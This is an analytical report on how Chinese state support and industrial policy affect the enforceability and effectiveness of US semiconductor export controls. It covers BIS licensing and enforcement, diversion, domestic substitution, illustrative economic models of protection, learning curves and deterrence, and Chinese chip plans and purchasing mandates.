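# How Chinese state support and industrial policy affect the enforceability of semiconductor export controls

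## What the export controls restrict and what enforcing them involves

The United States restricts what its own companies, and many foreign ones, may sell to China's semiconductor industry. The restrictions cover advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the machines and software used to make them, and some kinds of expert help. Legally, they are export controls, which require anyone sending a listed item abroad to get a government licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

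In 2014, before most of these rules existed, China's government set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). It has since subsidised chip companies, pressed organisations to buy domestic products and recruited engineers with foreign training. This support can help Chinese firms get restricted goods despite the rules. It can also help them do without those goods, a separate problem for Washington that inspections cannot solve.

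### From design to data centre

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, which suits AI because training and running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs these chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and produce a set of files containing the design. The leading suppliers of this software are two other American firms, Cadence and Synopsys.

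The files go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. The foundry builds the circuit on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. It deposits a thin film, projects a pattern onto it with light, etches away the unwanted material and inspects the result, repeating these steps dozens of times. Each step needs its own machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in deposition and etching, and the American firm KLA in inspection, according to DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply?*. Two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, are growing quickly inside Chinese factories.

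Printing the pattern is the hardest step to replace. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines. According to MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML has sold China many older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines but no EUV machines. A foundry can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure adds cost and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

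The chip industry labels each manufacturing generation, or process node, with a number such as 7 nm or 5 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, by MacroPolo's count. SMIC, China's leading foundry, trails TSMC.

A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years at the precisions AI mostly uses, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. Memory has therefore become a tighter constraint with each generation. MacroPolo lists three HBM producers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South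 Korea and Micron in the United States. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) leads the Chinese effort to produce HBM.

Packaging firms then join the processor and the memory stacks into one module. China is stronger at this stage, with about a quarter of the world market for packaging and testing. Finally, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the modules into machines, and operators link thousands of those machines in a data centre. A customer in another country can rent the computing power without acquiring any chips.

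American companies supply the design software that China cannot easily replace, and some of the equipment and memory. Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and Korean companies supply the rest. Lin adds in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that the United States and its partners control many lesser-known inputs. A US law that applied only within the United States would not cover most of this supply.

### The legal instruments

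The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act gives the President authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS puts such items on the Commerce Control List, and whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item's classification on that list and its destination.

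For AI chips, the list sets a performance threshold. BIS calculates a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The main threshold since October 2023 has been 4,800. BIS also considers performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, so that a designer gains little by splitting one big processor into several small ones. Numerical limits are easy to check, but they also let chip designers know exactly how powerful a product can be before it needs a licence.

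The Entity List instead restricts exports to organisations that BIS names. Sellers need a licence to send them goods that other Chinese buyers might get freely. BIS usually refuses, but between November 2020 and April 2021 it reportedly approved licences worth more than $100 billion for sales to SMIC and Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's best-known AI chips, according to the Congressional Research Service. A licence's value is a ceiling on sales, so actual shipments may have been far smaller. Another weakness is that the list covers only the firms and subsidiaries BIS has named. The Affiliates Rule, which would automatically cover majority-owned affiliates, is suspended. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) argued that lists of firms "cannot keep pace" with China's buildout and its complex corporate structures, and called for restrictions on the whole country.

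The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to items that foreign companies make outside the United States using certain US technology, software or equipment. BIS widened the rule in 2020 to cover chips for Huawei. Because advanced foundries all use some American tools, a Taiwanese factory making a chip for a Chinese customer could now break US law even if nothing was shipped from the United States. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to more chips and chipmaking equipment and placed China-wide controls on HBM, which made the Korean memory makers subject to the controls.

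Since October 2022, the controls have also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to have a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even where the work involves no American product.

Such legal reach still depends on other governments. The Netherlands and Japan license equipment exports under their own rules, which do not exactly match the American ones. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in Congress on 2 April 2026, that would tighten equipment controls and press both countries to align.

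The rules have changed often, and not every change has tightened them. The Congressional Research Service gives a timeline up to September 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the newest rule.

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Added Huawei to the Entity List |
| May 2020 | Extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei |
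| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China; restricted US persons' work |
| October 2023 | Changed the performance measures to catch chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits |
| December 2024 | Controlled HBM and more equipment; added 140 organisations to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in three tiers, which it announced in May 2025 it would not enforce |
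| January 2026 | Opened Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case licensing for China |
| 19 November 2026 | Controlled chips used in data centres abroad that serve Chinese-headquartered companies; repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

### How enforcement works

Companies do most of the work of enforcement. An exporter first classifies its product by finding its entry on the control list, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. If the entry and the destination call for a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments and then applies one of several review policies. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, and some lawyers regard this policy as a ban in practice. Case-by-case review has no presumed outcome.

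The January 2026 rule is an example of what case-by-case review can require. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US sales. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must name remote users headquartered in China or several other countries. An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, which can confirm that the chips match the exporter's description but not where they will be a year later.

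Sellers also have to look into their buyers. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that should make a company ask more questions. Under the legal standard of knowledge, a firm is liable if it knew, or had good reason to know, that its goods were going somewhere forbidden. A middleman whose paperwork is in order may therefore go undetected. Enforcement also depends a good deal on how well thousands of compliance departments understand the rules, and BIS seems to be doing less to help them. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that government training and outreach have slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise describes BIS as stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

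After a sale, BIS officials can visit the buyer to check whether the goods are where they should be. In China, these visits require the Chinese government's cooperation, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed users there. This is probably the clearest case of Beijing directly affecting enforceability, and it doesn't involve subsidies.

BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by the agency's head (Kessler, 2026). A handful of cases can drive totals like these. A single settlement with Applied Materials, over the illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment, came to $252 million, more than three quarters of the 2025 total. The totals also don't show whether BIS is catching a larger share of violations or just charging more for the ones it catches.

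Penalties can also come years after the violations. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling design software to a Chinese military university from 2015 to 2021. BIS fined it $95 million, a decade after the first sales, but a fine cannot undo what the university learned in the meantime. Both companies are large American businesses with a great deal to lose, whereas a shell company with a rented office and no assets is much harder to deter.

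### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has a licensing arm and an enforcement arm. According to Kessler, the enforcement arm had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. That annual budget is less than the price of one EUV machine. Those officials police dual-use exports of every kind to every destination, not just chips or exports to China.

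The administration wants to greatly expand enforcement, and for fiscal year 2027 it requested $301 million, with 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. Kessler told Congress that the current staff have more cases and leads than they can handle. An agency head seeking money has an incentive to say that, but the numbers make it plausible. For BIS as a whole, the trade lawyer Torres (2026) gives an enacted budget of $235 million for 2026 and a request of $450 million for 2027, which matches the $215 million increase that the Department of Commerce (2026) describes. A Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

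BIS has not always spent its additional funding on chip controls. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. Most of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS used it mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office dealing with foreign technology in American supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs.

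### Three ways the controls lose force

The most familiar problem is diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a forbidden user or use, often through a third country. Some items are easier to divert than others. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that chipmaking machines come in small lots, are heavy, and need specialists to install and maintain them, while chips are small and made by the million. Design software can cross a border unnoticed. An agency should therefore expect to be much better at preventing the diversion of machines than of chips, even with the same staff.

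The state support that matters most for diversion is the network of linked companies. Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between civilian and military organisations, and it requires foreign firms in some sectors to take a partner with government ties. In November 2020, for example, Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a government-backed consortium. BIS did not list the new company, and Honor went back to buying from American suppliers. The state had to provide a buyer for this to happen, but did not have to organise any smuggling.

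An engineer who has spent fifteen years raising yields at a foreign foundry can also take that knowledge to a Chinese employer, and customs inspections cannot prevent it. The US persons rule covers some of these engineers, but it does not cover a Taiwanese or Korean engineer with no US residence, whom only home-country law can restrict. The Chinese state supports recruitment of these engineers through talent programmes, high salaries, and public money for the companies and laboratories that hire them.

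Substitution means replacing the controlled product with a Chinese one. Subsidies affect this most directly, especially those from the national semiconductor investment fund known as the Big Fund, along with purchasing mandates that guarantee domestic suppliers a customer. Substitution breaks no rule, so BIS has nothing to detect or punish. It can be extensive in some products. CSIS reports that Huawei's Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from Chinese sources and only 5 from elsewhere. That doesn't show that China could do the same for AI data centres, and the parts it finds hardest to replace are the ones described above.

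Analysts disagree about how much the controls caused this substitution. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* holds that they clearly accelerated the push for self-reliance. But the 2014 policy came years before the controls, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway. It is hard to say how much, because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

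Subsidies for replacing imported chips can also increase demand for diverted tools in the short run, because a new Chinese factory still needs imported tools to start operating. Some of the Chinese firms that BIS listed in September 2025 had allegedly supplied controlled equipment to SMIC.

### Enforceability and effectiveness

Enforceability is how well a government can detect, prevent and punish breaches of its export controls. It differs from effectiveness, which is how well the controls achieve their aim, such as limiting China's advanced computing, whether or not anyone breaches them.

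Even perfect enforcement of the October 2022 rule would not have stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H800 chip, because the sales were legal. The rule restricted chips that combined high computing performance with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for China that kept the powerful processor but slowed the link to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit. Chinese companies could buy it until BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023. One buyer was DeepSeek, the AI firm whose R1 model roughly matched leading American models in January 2025.

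Legal stockpiling raises the same difficulty. New controls take time to write, and buyers who expect them can order early. Chinese regulators may have made this easier. Antitrust terms they set in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The US government can also weaken the controls by changing its own policy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent US policy changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A reduction that large would weaken the controls more than a fair amount of smuggling would.

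Controls can also be evaded and still achieve much of their purpose. Smugglers might move a steady flow of chips into China while the equipment controls limit what Chinese foundries can make. Whether that counts as success depends on which aim is being judged. According to CSIS, the 2022 controls were meant to cut China off from high-end chips, stop it from making its own, and stop it from building the machines to make them.

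## Economic models of denial and subsidy

Economists have studied import protection for much longer than export denial, but one of their results applies to both. In *Import Protection as Export Promotion* (1984), Paul Krugman showed how a country that keeps out foreign goods can end up exporting its own. A US ban on chip sales to China also keeps foreign goods out of the Chinese market, though the exporting country imposes it. The ban works like a tariff high enough to stop imports of those chips, leaving Chinese designers to supply their home customers.

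### The protected market

Krugman's model has a domestic firm and a foreign firm that sell competing products in several countries. Each firm's cost of making one more unit falls as its output rises. If the domestic government closes its market, the domestic firm sells more at home and its costs fall, while the foreign firm loses sales and its costs rise. The domestic firm can then win customers in third countries, and those sales lower its costs further. Krugman got similar results when costs fell through research or production experience.

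To illustrate the first step with invented numbers, suppose the keenest Chinese buyer would pay at most $100,000 for an AI chip, and the price falls by $10,000 for every 100,000 chips sold per year. The foreign firm can make a chip for $10,000, and the domestic firm can make an equivalent one for $30,000. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given the other's output.

| | Both firms sell | Only the domestic firm sells |
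|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip | $46,700 | $65,000 |
| Domestic chips sold per year | 167,000 | 350,000 |
| All chips sold per year | 533,000 | 350,000 |
| Domestic firm's yearly profit | $2.8 billion | $12.3 billion |

The ban more than quadruples the domestic chip designer's profit without any subsidy. Chinese AI companies get a third fewer chips and pay more for each one. Washington wants this shortage, but the higher profit also gives the chip designer more money to spend on research.

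Higher prices also let in weaker producers. A third firm with costs of $50,000 per chip could not survive at the first price but could at the second. In Kyungtae Park's *A Model of the Chip War* (2021), less productive firms enter the market when a government cuts off supply at a choke point, and the sanction helps foreign firms and hurts domestic ones unless nearly all existing and new suppliers cooperate.

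Those foreign firms need not be Chinese. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, modelled a complete break between US chip firms and China for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours minimal chip controls. US firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. A ban by the United States alone therefore protects Chinese firms much less than Krugman's closed market would. If US allies joined the ban, China would lose more supply and its own firms would gain more protection. Sojun Park (2026) likewise argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the effect of the controls depends on how global supply is structured.

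The record since 2022 doesn't clearly show third countries replacing the supply that US controls cut off. Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, found that Korean chip exports fell significantly after the October 2022 rules, with memory among the hardest-hit products. The world memory market was also in a slump then, so the effect of the controls is hard to isolate.

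An export ban differs from a tariff in two ways. In Krugman's model, the domestic firm can still buy any machines it wants, but the US controls cover chipmaking tools as well as chips, so they raise a Chinese producer's costs while removing its competitor. The foreign government also decides when the protection ends. A company that builds a factory because Nvidia's chips are unavailable could lose its customers as soon as the US lifts the ban.

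Beijing can remove that risk by closing the market itself. Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security* reports that Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect domestic industry after Washington allowed the sales. At least for that chip, China's government apparently valued the protection more than the computing power.

That choice makes more sense if chips become more useful as more people use them. Programmers write software for popular chips, which makes those chips more attractive to new buyers. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, model this network effect as a two-country game. Each government first announces a research subsidy for its own firm, and the importing government also sets a tax on the foreign firm's sales. The firms then choose their output and research spending. When the two products compete for the same buyers,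 one government's subsidy gives the other a reason to subsidise too.

The two countries together lose from this contest when network effects are weak. If network effects are strong and the products differ enough, both can gain, and the importing government may even do best by subsidising the foreign product. A tax close to 100 percent would work like a ban in this model, because the foreign firm would keep almost none of its revenue. But the importing government would choose such a tax only if it served its own country, whereas Beijing has no such choice under a US ban.

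Krugman's argument that exclusion raises the foreign firm's costs is weaker for Nvidia, which has plenty of customers elsewhere. It may apply more to toolmakers that rely heavily on Chinese orders. An article in Lawfare describes export controls as effectively taxing research at the firms Washington relies on for its lead, and proposes tax credits to offset this.

### A learning-curve example

Chipmakers improve with practice because engineers find and remove the causes of defects batch by batch. A learning curve summarizes this improvement as the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. The example below is only illustrative.

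Suppose a domestic firm has made 100,000 AI chips, and its latest cost $30,000 to make. An equivalent foreign chip costs $10,000. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the domestic cost by 20 percent, so after *n* doublings the cost is $30,000 × 0.8ⁿ. This reaches $10,000 when *n* is about 4.9, when the firm has made roughly 3 million chips in total. The state pays the difference between the domestic cost and $10,000 on every chip.

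| Doublings | Cumulative output | Unit cost | Subsidy since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $30,000 | – |
| 1 | 200,000 | $24,000 | $1.7 billion |
| 2 | 400,000 | $19,200 | $2.2 billion |
| 3 | 800,000 | $15,400 | $2.8 billion |
| 4 | 1.6 million | $12,300 | $2.9 billion |
| 4.9 | 3.0 million | $10,000 | $1.4 billion |

The total cost is about $11 billion, or $3,700 per chip. By comparison, Hashimzade and Sun put the capital of the Big Fund's third phase at about $47.5 billion, but that money is for the whole industry.

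The total depends heavily on the learning rate. If each doubling cut costs by 10 percent instead of 20, parity would take more than ten doublings, 138 million chips and $244 billion. No market would absorb that many chips of one generation, so the firm would never reach parity. An analyst who slightly overestimates the learning rate can therefore conclude that a programme would be cheap when it has no chance of succeeding.

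The example also assumes that the foreign cost stays constant, but Nvidia's and TSMC's costs fall too as they gain production experience. If both sides were on the same learning curve, a threefold cost gap would mean the foreign producer had made about 30 times as many chips. To close the gap, the domestic firm would have to match that cumulative output while its competitor kept adding to it.

However, the $11 billion figure is calculated as if buyers could get the foreign chip at cost. During a ban they can't, so the domestic firm can charge them more than its own costs. Chinese AI companies then cover the gap, and the treasury may pay very little. If foreign chips become available again, the treasury would have to cover the gap unless Beijing keeps them out.

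Now suppose a missing tool keeps the cost per chip from falling below $15,000. In a foundry without EUV machines, for example, practice makes the extra exposures more reliable but not unnecessary. The firm reaches the $15,000 limit after about three doublings and $7 billion in subsidies. From then on, each chip needs $5,000 of support for as long as the foreign chip sells for $10,000. At a million chips a year, that is $5 billion annually.

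A wealthy state could pay that for decades, so a cost floor makes substitution expensive without preventing it. A limit on quantity is harder to overcome with money. If the shortage of machines held output to 200,000 working chips a year, making the original 3 million would take almost 15 years, even with no cost floor. Either limit lasts only until the foundry smuggles in the missing tool or a Chinese supplier learns to build it. The actual yields of Chinese foundries, discussed later, help show how close they are to such limits.

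### Strict rules, lax rules and the rival's response

The learning curve treats US policy as fixed, whereas game theory models situations in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses a Stackelberg game, in which the United States first chooses how strict its controls will be and China, after seeing that choice, decides how to adapt. The study concludes that current American advantages in semiconductors can force China into difficult trade-offs. Those advantages could shrink as China's subsidies take effect, so a conclusion about one round of the game may not hold for the next.

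According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the game-theoretic model in Yoon, Oh and colleagues' *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026) implies that very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, while lax ones encourage circumvention. Tightening a weak rule may therefore reduce smuggling at first and later begin to speed up the rival's innovation.

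A simple game, with payoffs invented for this report, shows how both parts can be true. The US government chooses how much to spend on enforcement, and a Chinese buyer chooses between smuggling chips and developing its own. Smuggling costs the buyer $20 million to arrange, whether or not it succeeds, and is worth $100 million if it does. Developing a chip is worth $40 million after costs.

If enforcement stops 20 percent of shipments, smuggling brings in $60 million on average and the buyer smuggles. At 60 percent, smuggling brings in only $20 million, so the buyer develops its own chip instead. The buyer switches at 40 percent. Washington's best enforcement level could be just below 40 percent or well above it, depending on how it weighs chips that leak now against a rival industry later.

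Chinese state support changes the share of shipments that enforcement must stop before the buyer switches from smuggling American chips to replacing them. A $15 million development subsidy lowers that share from 40 to 25 percent, so enforcement that stops 30 percent of shipments now leads the buyer to replace American chips rather than remain dependent on them. State help with smuggling raises the share, which reaches 50 percent if government-linked companies halve the cost of arranging a shipment.

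Real buyers can do both, and many probably do. They also have options outside this game. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a buyer without top chips can use more of the weaker ones or rent computing power. They expect denial to encourage smuggling in the short term and to strengthen the incentive for a supply chain without US involvement in the longer term, which is broadly what Yoon and colleagues' result would suggest.

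*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of dual-use products with military applications, comparing products under the rule with similar ones that narrowly escaped it. Affected Chinese firms sharply reduced their imports of the restricted products, while their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patenting by 41.3 percent. This is good evidence that denial can increase inventive effort. But patenting an invention is much easier than building a working lithography machine, and the products restricted in 2007 may have been easier to replace than such machines.

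Leaving out the target's response can also greatly exaggerate a supplying country's power. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) measures this power as the target's loss divided by the supplier's own loss. In one example, a passive target loses 7 units of labour while the supplier loses 6, a ratio of 7/6. If the target responds strategically, it loses only 2 and the supplier loses 11, so the ratio drops to 2/11. These numbers come from a small abstract network and do not measure the size of the effect in the semiconductor industry.

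Washington cares about security as well as economic losses. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a technologically leading country and a lagging one that can both spend on weapons. In their model, a transfer of dual-use technology affects each country's security as well as its income, so a government could have reason to refuse a sale that would make both countries richer.

### Deterring an intermediary

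The share of shipments that a rule stops depends largely on middlemen. In the standard economic model of deterrence, which comes from Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, a person breaks a rule if the expected profit exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty.

The penalties for export control violations look severe. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) lists civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation, which the government adjusts for inflation, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The Export Control Reform Act also allows a civil fine of twice the transaction's value if that is higher.

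If an intermediary buys $10 million worth of chips and resells them in China for $12 million, it makes a profit of $2 million. If it has enough assets in the United States to pay a fine of twice the purchase price, or $20 million, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to make the deal unattractive. A shell company with $100,000 in the bank can lose only $100,000, so the same fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. Seizing the chips before the buyer pays would hurt the shell company more, because it would lose the $10 million it had spent on them.

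State money changes the seller's calculation by letting the buyer pay more. The table gives the probability of being caught at which each deal breaks even, for markups of 20 and 50 percent.

| Intermediary and sanction | 20 percent markup | 50 percent markup |
|---|---|---|
| Company with US assets pays the $20 million fine | 10 percent | 25 percent |
| Shell company loses its $100,000 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
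| Shell company loses the chips before payment | 17 percent | 33 percent |
| Shell company loses the chips, but the buyer had paid in advance | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

Advance payment may be the most useful thing a state-backed buyer can offer, since it moves the risk of seizure from the smuggler to a buyer that US courts can't reach. Prison can still deter individuals, but only those who live in or travel to a country that would arrest them. If BIS adds a smuggler's shell company to the Entity List, the owner can register another.

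BIS therefore deters companies further up the supply chain more effectively. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that American suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers that came under export controls. The suppliers also became less likely to take on other Chinese customers, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods along. The threat of liability thus deters the firms it can reach, but it also leads them to give up some legal business.

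In the learning-curve example, a fall in the price of domestic chips also limits what smugglers can charge, because no buyer should pay more for a smuggled chip than for an equivalent domestic one. If the domestic chip sells for $30,000 and the foreign one for $10,000, the markup can reach 200 percent, and customs would have to seize two thirds of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable. If the domestic price falls to $15,000, the maximum markup falls to 50 percent and seizing a third is enough. Successful subsidies can therefore make a chip ban easier to enforce while reducing what it achieves. This does not apply to chipmaking tools with no Chinese equivalent, because new factories increase demand for them.

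### Which assumptions researchers can measure

These models depend on quantities that range from easy to impossible to observe.

| Model | Assumption | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Protected market | Domestic firms win the customers that foreign firms leave | Sales and market shares, once they become public |
| Protected market | Firms expect the protection to last | Investment plans give hints; future US policy is unknowable |
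| Learning curve | Each doubling cuts cost by the same percentage | Yields and prices allow estimates; foundries keep their costs secret |
| Learning curve | A missing tool sets a fixed floor | Engineers can estimate the cost of extra exposures, but not when a domestic tool will arrive |
| Strictness games | Denial increases the rival's research | Research spending and patents, as Liu and colleagues measured |
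| Strictness games | Each side knows what the other wants | Only indirectly, from what governments say and do |
| Deterrence | The intermediary weighs profit against punishment | Court records and black-market prices reveal some markups |
| Deterrence | The intermediary can judge the chance of detection | Only the cases that investigators find |

The chance of detection is the hardest part of enforceability to judge. BIS can count the illegal shipments it finds, but calculating a detection rate also requires the number it misses. Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* reports that enforcement capacity has not kept pace with the breadth of the controls, which suggests a low or falling rate but doesn't give a figure. If Beijing allowed random inspections of buyers, they would provide an estimate.

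## Chinese plans and purchasing orders

The models in the previous section depend partly on what each government wants. China's government has published targets for its chip industry since 2006. More recently it has reportedly told telecom operators, data centres, chipmakers and internet companies what to buy. These targets and orders are good evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of results, because Beijing has missed important targets and relaxed some of its orders.

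### Twenty years of targets

In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a science and technology plan that ran to 2020. It aimed to cut the country's dependence on foreign technology to below 30 percent and set up 16 "megaprojects", or large state research programmes. The first on the published list covered advanced chips and their basic software, and the second covered chip manufacturing technology. This push for domestic chips began 13 years before BIS put Huawei on the Entity List.

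The 2006 plan mainly supported research, while the State Council's 2014 chip guidelines were closer to a business plan. They set revenue goals, called for mass production at 16 or 14 nm by 2020, and led to the creation of the Big Fund. SMIC began producing 14 nm chips in late 2019, so China roughly met the production target, though at small volumes.

In 2015 the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a programme for ten high-technology industries. It contained the best-known target, which CSIS describes as 70 percent domestic supply of chips by the end of 2025. CSIS puts the actual share that year at about 30 percent of domestic consumption.

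The size of the shortfall depends on how the target and "domestic" are defined. The published text applied the 70 percent to core components and basic materials in general, but analysts have usually read it as a chip target. "Domestic" can mean either made in China or made by a Chinese company. For 2021, the market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China supplied 16.7 percent of the country's chips by value, but that Chinese-owned companies supplied only 6.6 percent. Foreign firms with factories in China, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, accounted for most of the gap.

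The programme missed its target in large part because Chinese companies kept buying foreign chips. According to CSIS, officials pressed them for decades to buy more local chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips generally performed better. State money did expand production of older types of chip. China's capacity for those grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and it now has about half the world total. Most of this growth was in chips that the US controls do not cover.

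After American officials attacked Made in China 2025 in 2018, Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning it in public, but state support for chips continued. Officials' silence about a plan is therefore poor evidence that the policy has changed.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released the newest plan, for electronics manufacturing up to 2030, on 15 September 2026 with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. According to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), the plan has 17 tasks, and "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" ranks first among those for strengthening the industry's foundations. Analysts in the article take "full-chain" to cover design, manufacturing, packaging, equipment, materials and design software. The plan also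 supports AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

That list closely matches what the United States and its allies control. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a research institute in Beijing, told state media that the measures focus on the points where China is easiest to restrict.

The main numerical target, which is much less specific, is for the whole electronics manufacturing sector to have annual revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, about 10 trillion yuan more than now. Growth of roughly 8 to 11 percent a year would be enough, and revenue grew 18.5 percent in the first half of 2026. Manufacturers could reach the target by selling more phones and servers, without any progress in lithography. Beijing is much less likely to miss this target than the 70 percent one, but meeting it would be weak evidence of self-sufficiency.

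### Who coordinates

The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission ranks above the ministries. The party created it in March 2023 to set priorities and coordinate work that many agencies had handled separately. Reuters reported in December 2025 that its head, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, runs the semiconductor strategy, and that Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes. The commission publishes little about its work, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it overrules a ministry.

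MIIT and the NDRC turn priorities into industry plans. MIIT also regulates the telecom operators, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can object to a foreign product on security grounds.

Provinces also set their own targets. In January 2026 Zhejiang, a wealthy coastal province, said it aimed to design and make chips at 7 to 3 nm within five years, according to CSIS. CSIS also finds that the equipment controls have so far kept China from producing much beyond 7 nm. Provincial officials compete for central approval and investment, so such a target may reflect ambition more than a technical forecast.

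### How a purchasing mandate works

Plans and subsidies did not overcome buyers' preference for foreign chips, so officials also tell organisations what to buy. They usually start with those that depend on the state for money, permits or senior appointments.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had told state-owned telecom operators to inspect their networks for foreign chips and draw up timetables for replacing them by 2027. The operators' executives owe their jobs to the party, so they can hardly refuse. The operators can write tenders that only Chinese suppliers can win, and the ministry can check their progress against the timetables.

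Suppose an operator needs the computing power of 10,000 foreign chips, which cost $10,000 each. A domestic chip costs the same but has half the computing power. Under a mandate to buy domestic chips, the operator buys 20,000 of them and spends $200 million instead of $100 million. It also needs more electricity and floor space. The extra $100 million helps the domestic chipmaker much as a grant would, but it doesn't appear in any subsidy budget.

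The chipmaker also sells 20,000 chips instead of none. A buyer with no alternative needs more chips if each one is worse, and the extra sales move the chipmaker along the learning curve faster. The operator's engineers report faults and adapt their software, which makes it easier to keep using the domestic chip even if the mandate ends. The operator's customers pay more or get a worse service.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese authorities had also told data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on those further along. *Two Can Play at That Game*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026), reports a milder rule in Shanghai and other cities, which had begun requiring state-owned data centres to get more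 than half their chips from domestic suppliers.

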